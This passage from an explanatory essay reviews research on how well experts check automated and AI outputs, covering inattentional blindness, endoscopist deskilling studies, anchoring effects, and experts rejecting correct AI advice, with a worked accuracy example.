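| A patient's head moving during surgery | 83% of medical students | 42% of anaesthetists |

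Experienced police officers did better with the gun, which they have good reason to look for. The anaesthetists did worse with the head movement, perhaps because years of work had taught them which events to ignore, while the students didn't yet know what was normal and so watched everything. This explanation is speculative, and the small differences for the oxygen supply and the catheter could be due to chance. Hults and colleagues consider the role of expertise uncertain, mainly because most of the studies were small.

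An automated aid can narrow a search, just as an instruction to find nodules does. Hults and colleagues found that surgeons with navigation displays superimposed on their view worked more efficiently but were less likely to notice other problems. Earlier studies had found the same with pilots. A radiologist busy judging the computer's marks on a scan may likewise overlook what it left unmarked.

Hiring people with better general abilities probably won't solve this. Hults and colleagues describe an analysis of 74 samples that found little connection between scores on standard cognitive ability tests and noticing unexpected objects. Training may help people expect a particular failure, but the benefit could be as narrow as it was for the AutoCAMS trainees who had experienced only missed alarms.

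### Skills that people stop practising

Automation may also weaken the skills that people need to recognise its errors. Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

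In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen. They switched it off on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

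Other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Their total colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, rather than change their habits.

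Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. However, they had no data on bowel inspection times, which might have shown whether endoscopists were rushing.

Colonoscopies with AI give another reason for caution. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Busier schedules or patients with fewer adenomas could explain this, because either would lower detection with or without AI. A loss of skill that the AI only partly offset could also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so any decline was probably in less dangerous growths.

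Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in a letter with the same title as the study. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might search each image less closely but take more care to bring the whole bowel lining into view. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe when hospitals do not preserve the skills needed if the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

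In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. They also cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that excessive automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. But flying by hand is a different skill from noticing an automation failure, so a pilot might land less smoothly after years of using an autopilot and still recognise a wrong setting at once.

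Later research has not found a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The seven less experienced endoscopists found more while using AI and showed no significant loss or gain afterwards.

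The Polish and Norwegian results may both be correct. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. The Norwegian study also counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a decline limited to smaller ones.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided detection. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that endoscopists may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

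These studies measured how well endoscopists performed without AI, which mainly shows whether they can still find growths themselves. None measured whether endoscopists noticed growths that a working AI had missed.

### Influences that experts don't notice

An output may already have affected an expert's judgement by the time they check it. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents and students toured a house and estimated its value after seeing a listing price that the researchers had manipulated. Both groups gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher, an effect called anchoring. Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that the price affected the agents as strongly as the students, although the agents averaged seven to nine years' experience. The students admitted its influence, while the agents largely denied it and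 credited their professional judgement.

*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study, measured an anchoring index of 67% among professional agents. The index is usually the difference between people's estimates divided by the difference between the prices they saw:

anchoring index = difference in estimates / difference in anchors

If two groups of agents saw listing prices $30,000 apart, an index of 67% would put their typical estimates about $20,000 apart.

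Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a real listing price reflects what an owner or another agent thinks the house is worth. That defence doesn't apply to another experiment Requarth describes, in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence. The number they rolled influenced the sentence, even though it had nothing to do with the case.

These experiments did not involve automation, but an AI's estimate can also act as an anchor, as it seems to have done for the pathologists estimating tumour cells. If an AI's number changes what an expert considers plausible, the expert will find it harder to notice when the number is wrong. Experts who believe they were not influenced also have little reason to look again.

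Requarth argues that expertise mainly helps people notice a wrong suggestion, and helps less with noticing that their whole view of a problem has shifted. The analysts who repeated a coding agent's arguments without mentioning the agent may be an example of such an unnoticed shift, although some may have known where the arguments came from and seen no reason to say so. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has followed scientists over time to see whether AI shifts their thinking in their own field without their noticing.

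### Rejecting correct advice

Experts also follow wrong advice less often if they simply ignore more advice. Wolczynski and colleagues review research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In other research they cite, professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. In their own finance experiment, self-rated experts accepted less advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own opinion.

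Rejecting correct advice might also explain why doctors sometimes gain little from a capable AI. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test this. Some physicians may instead have asked the model poor questions.

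Researchers can easily miss the harm of rejecting good advice if they look only at what people do when the AI is wrong. Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time, and that neither an expert nor a novice can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The expert, who is right 80% of the time when working alone, adopts the AI's answer in 20% of cases. The novice, who is right 60% of the time when working alone, adopts it in 80%.

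| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 64% | 12% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 84% | 92% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 84% |

The expert follows fewer of the AI's wrong answers only because they follow fewer of its answers, right or wrong, and the novice does slightly better overall. A researcher who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that the expert was much better at detecting the AI's errors.

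People who are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice should show a larger gap between how often they follow each. The results for qualified radiographers showed some sign of a larger gap but did not establish it.

A general reluctance to take advice can still limit errors if the AI fails. If the AI in the example broke down and got every case wrong, the expert would still be right 64% of the time and the novice only 12%. But if the AI kept working normally, the expert could raise their accuracy from 82% to 90% by copying all of the AI's answers.
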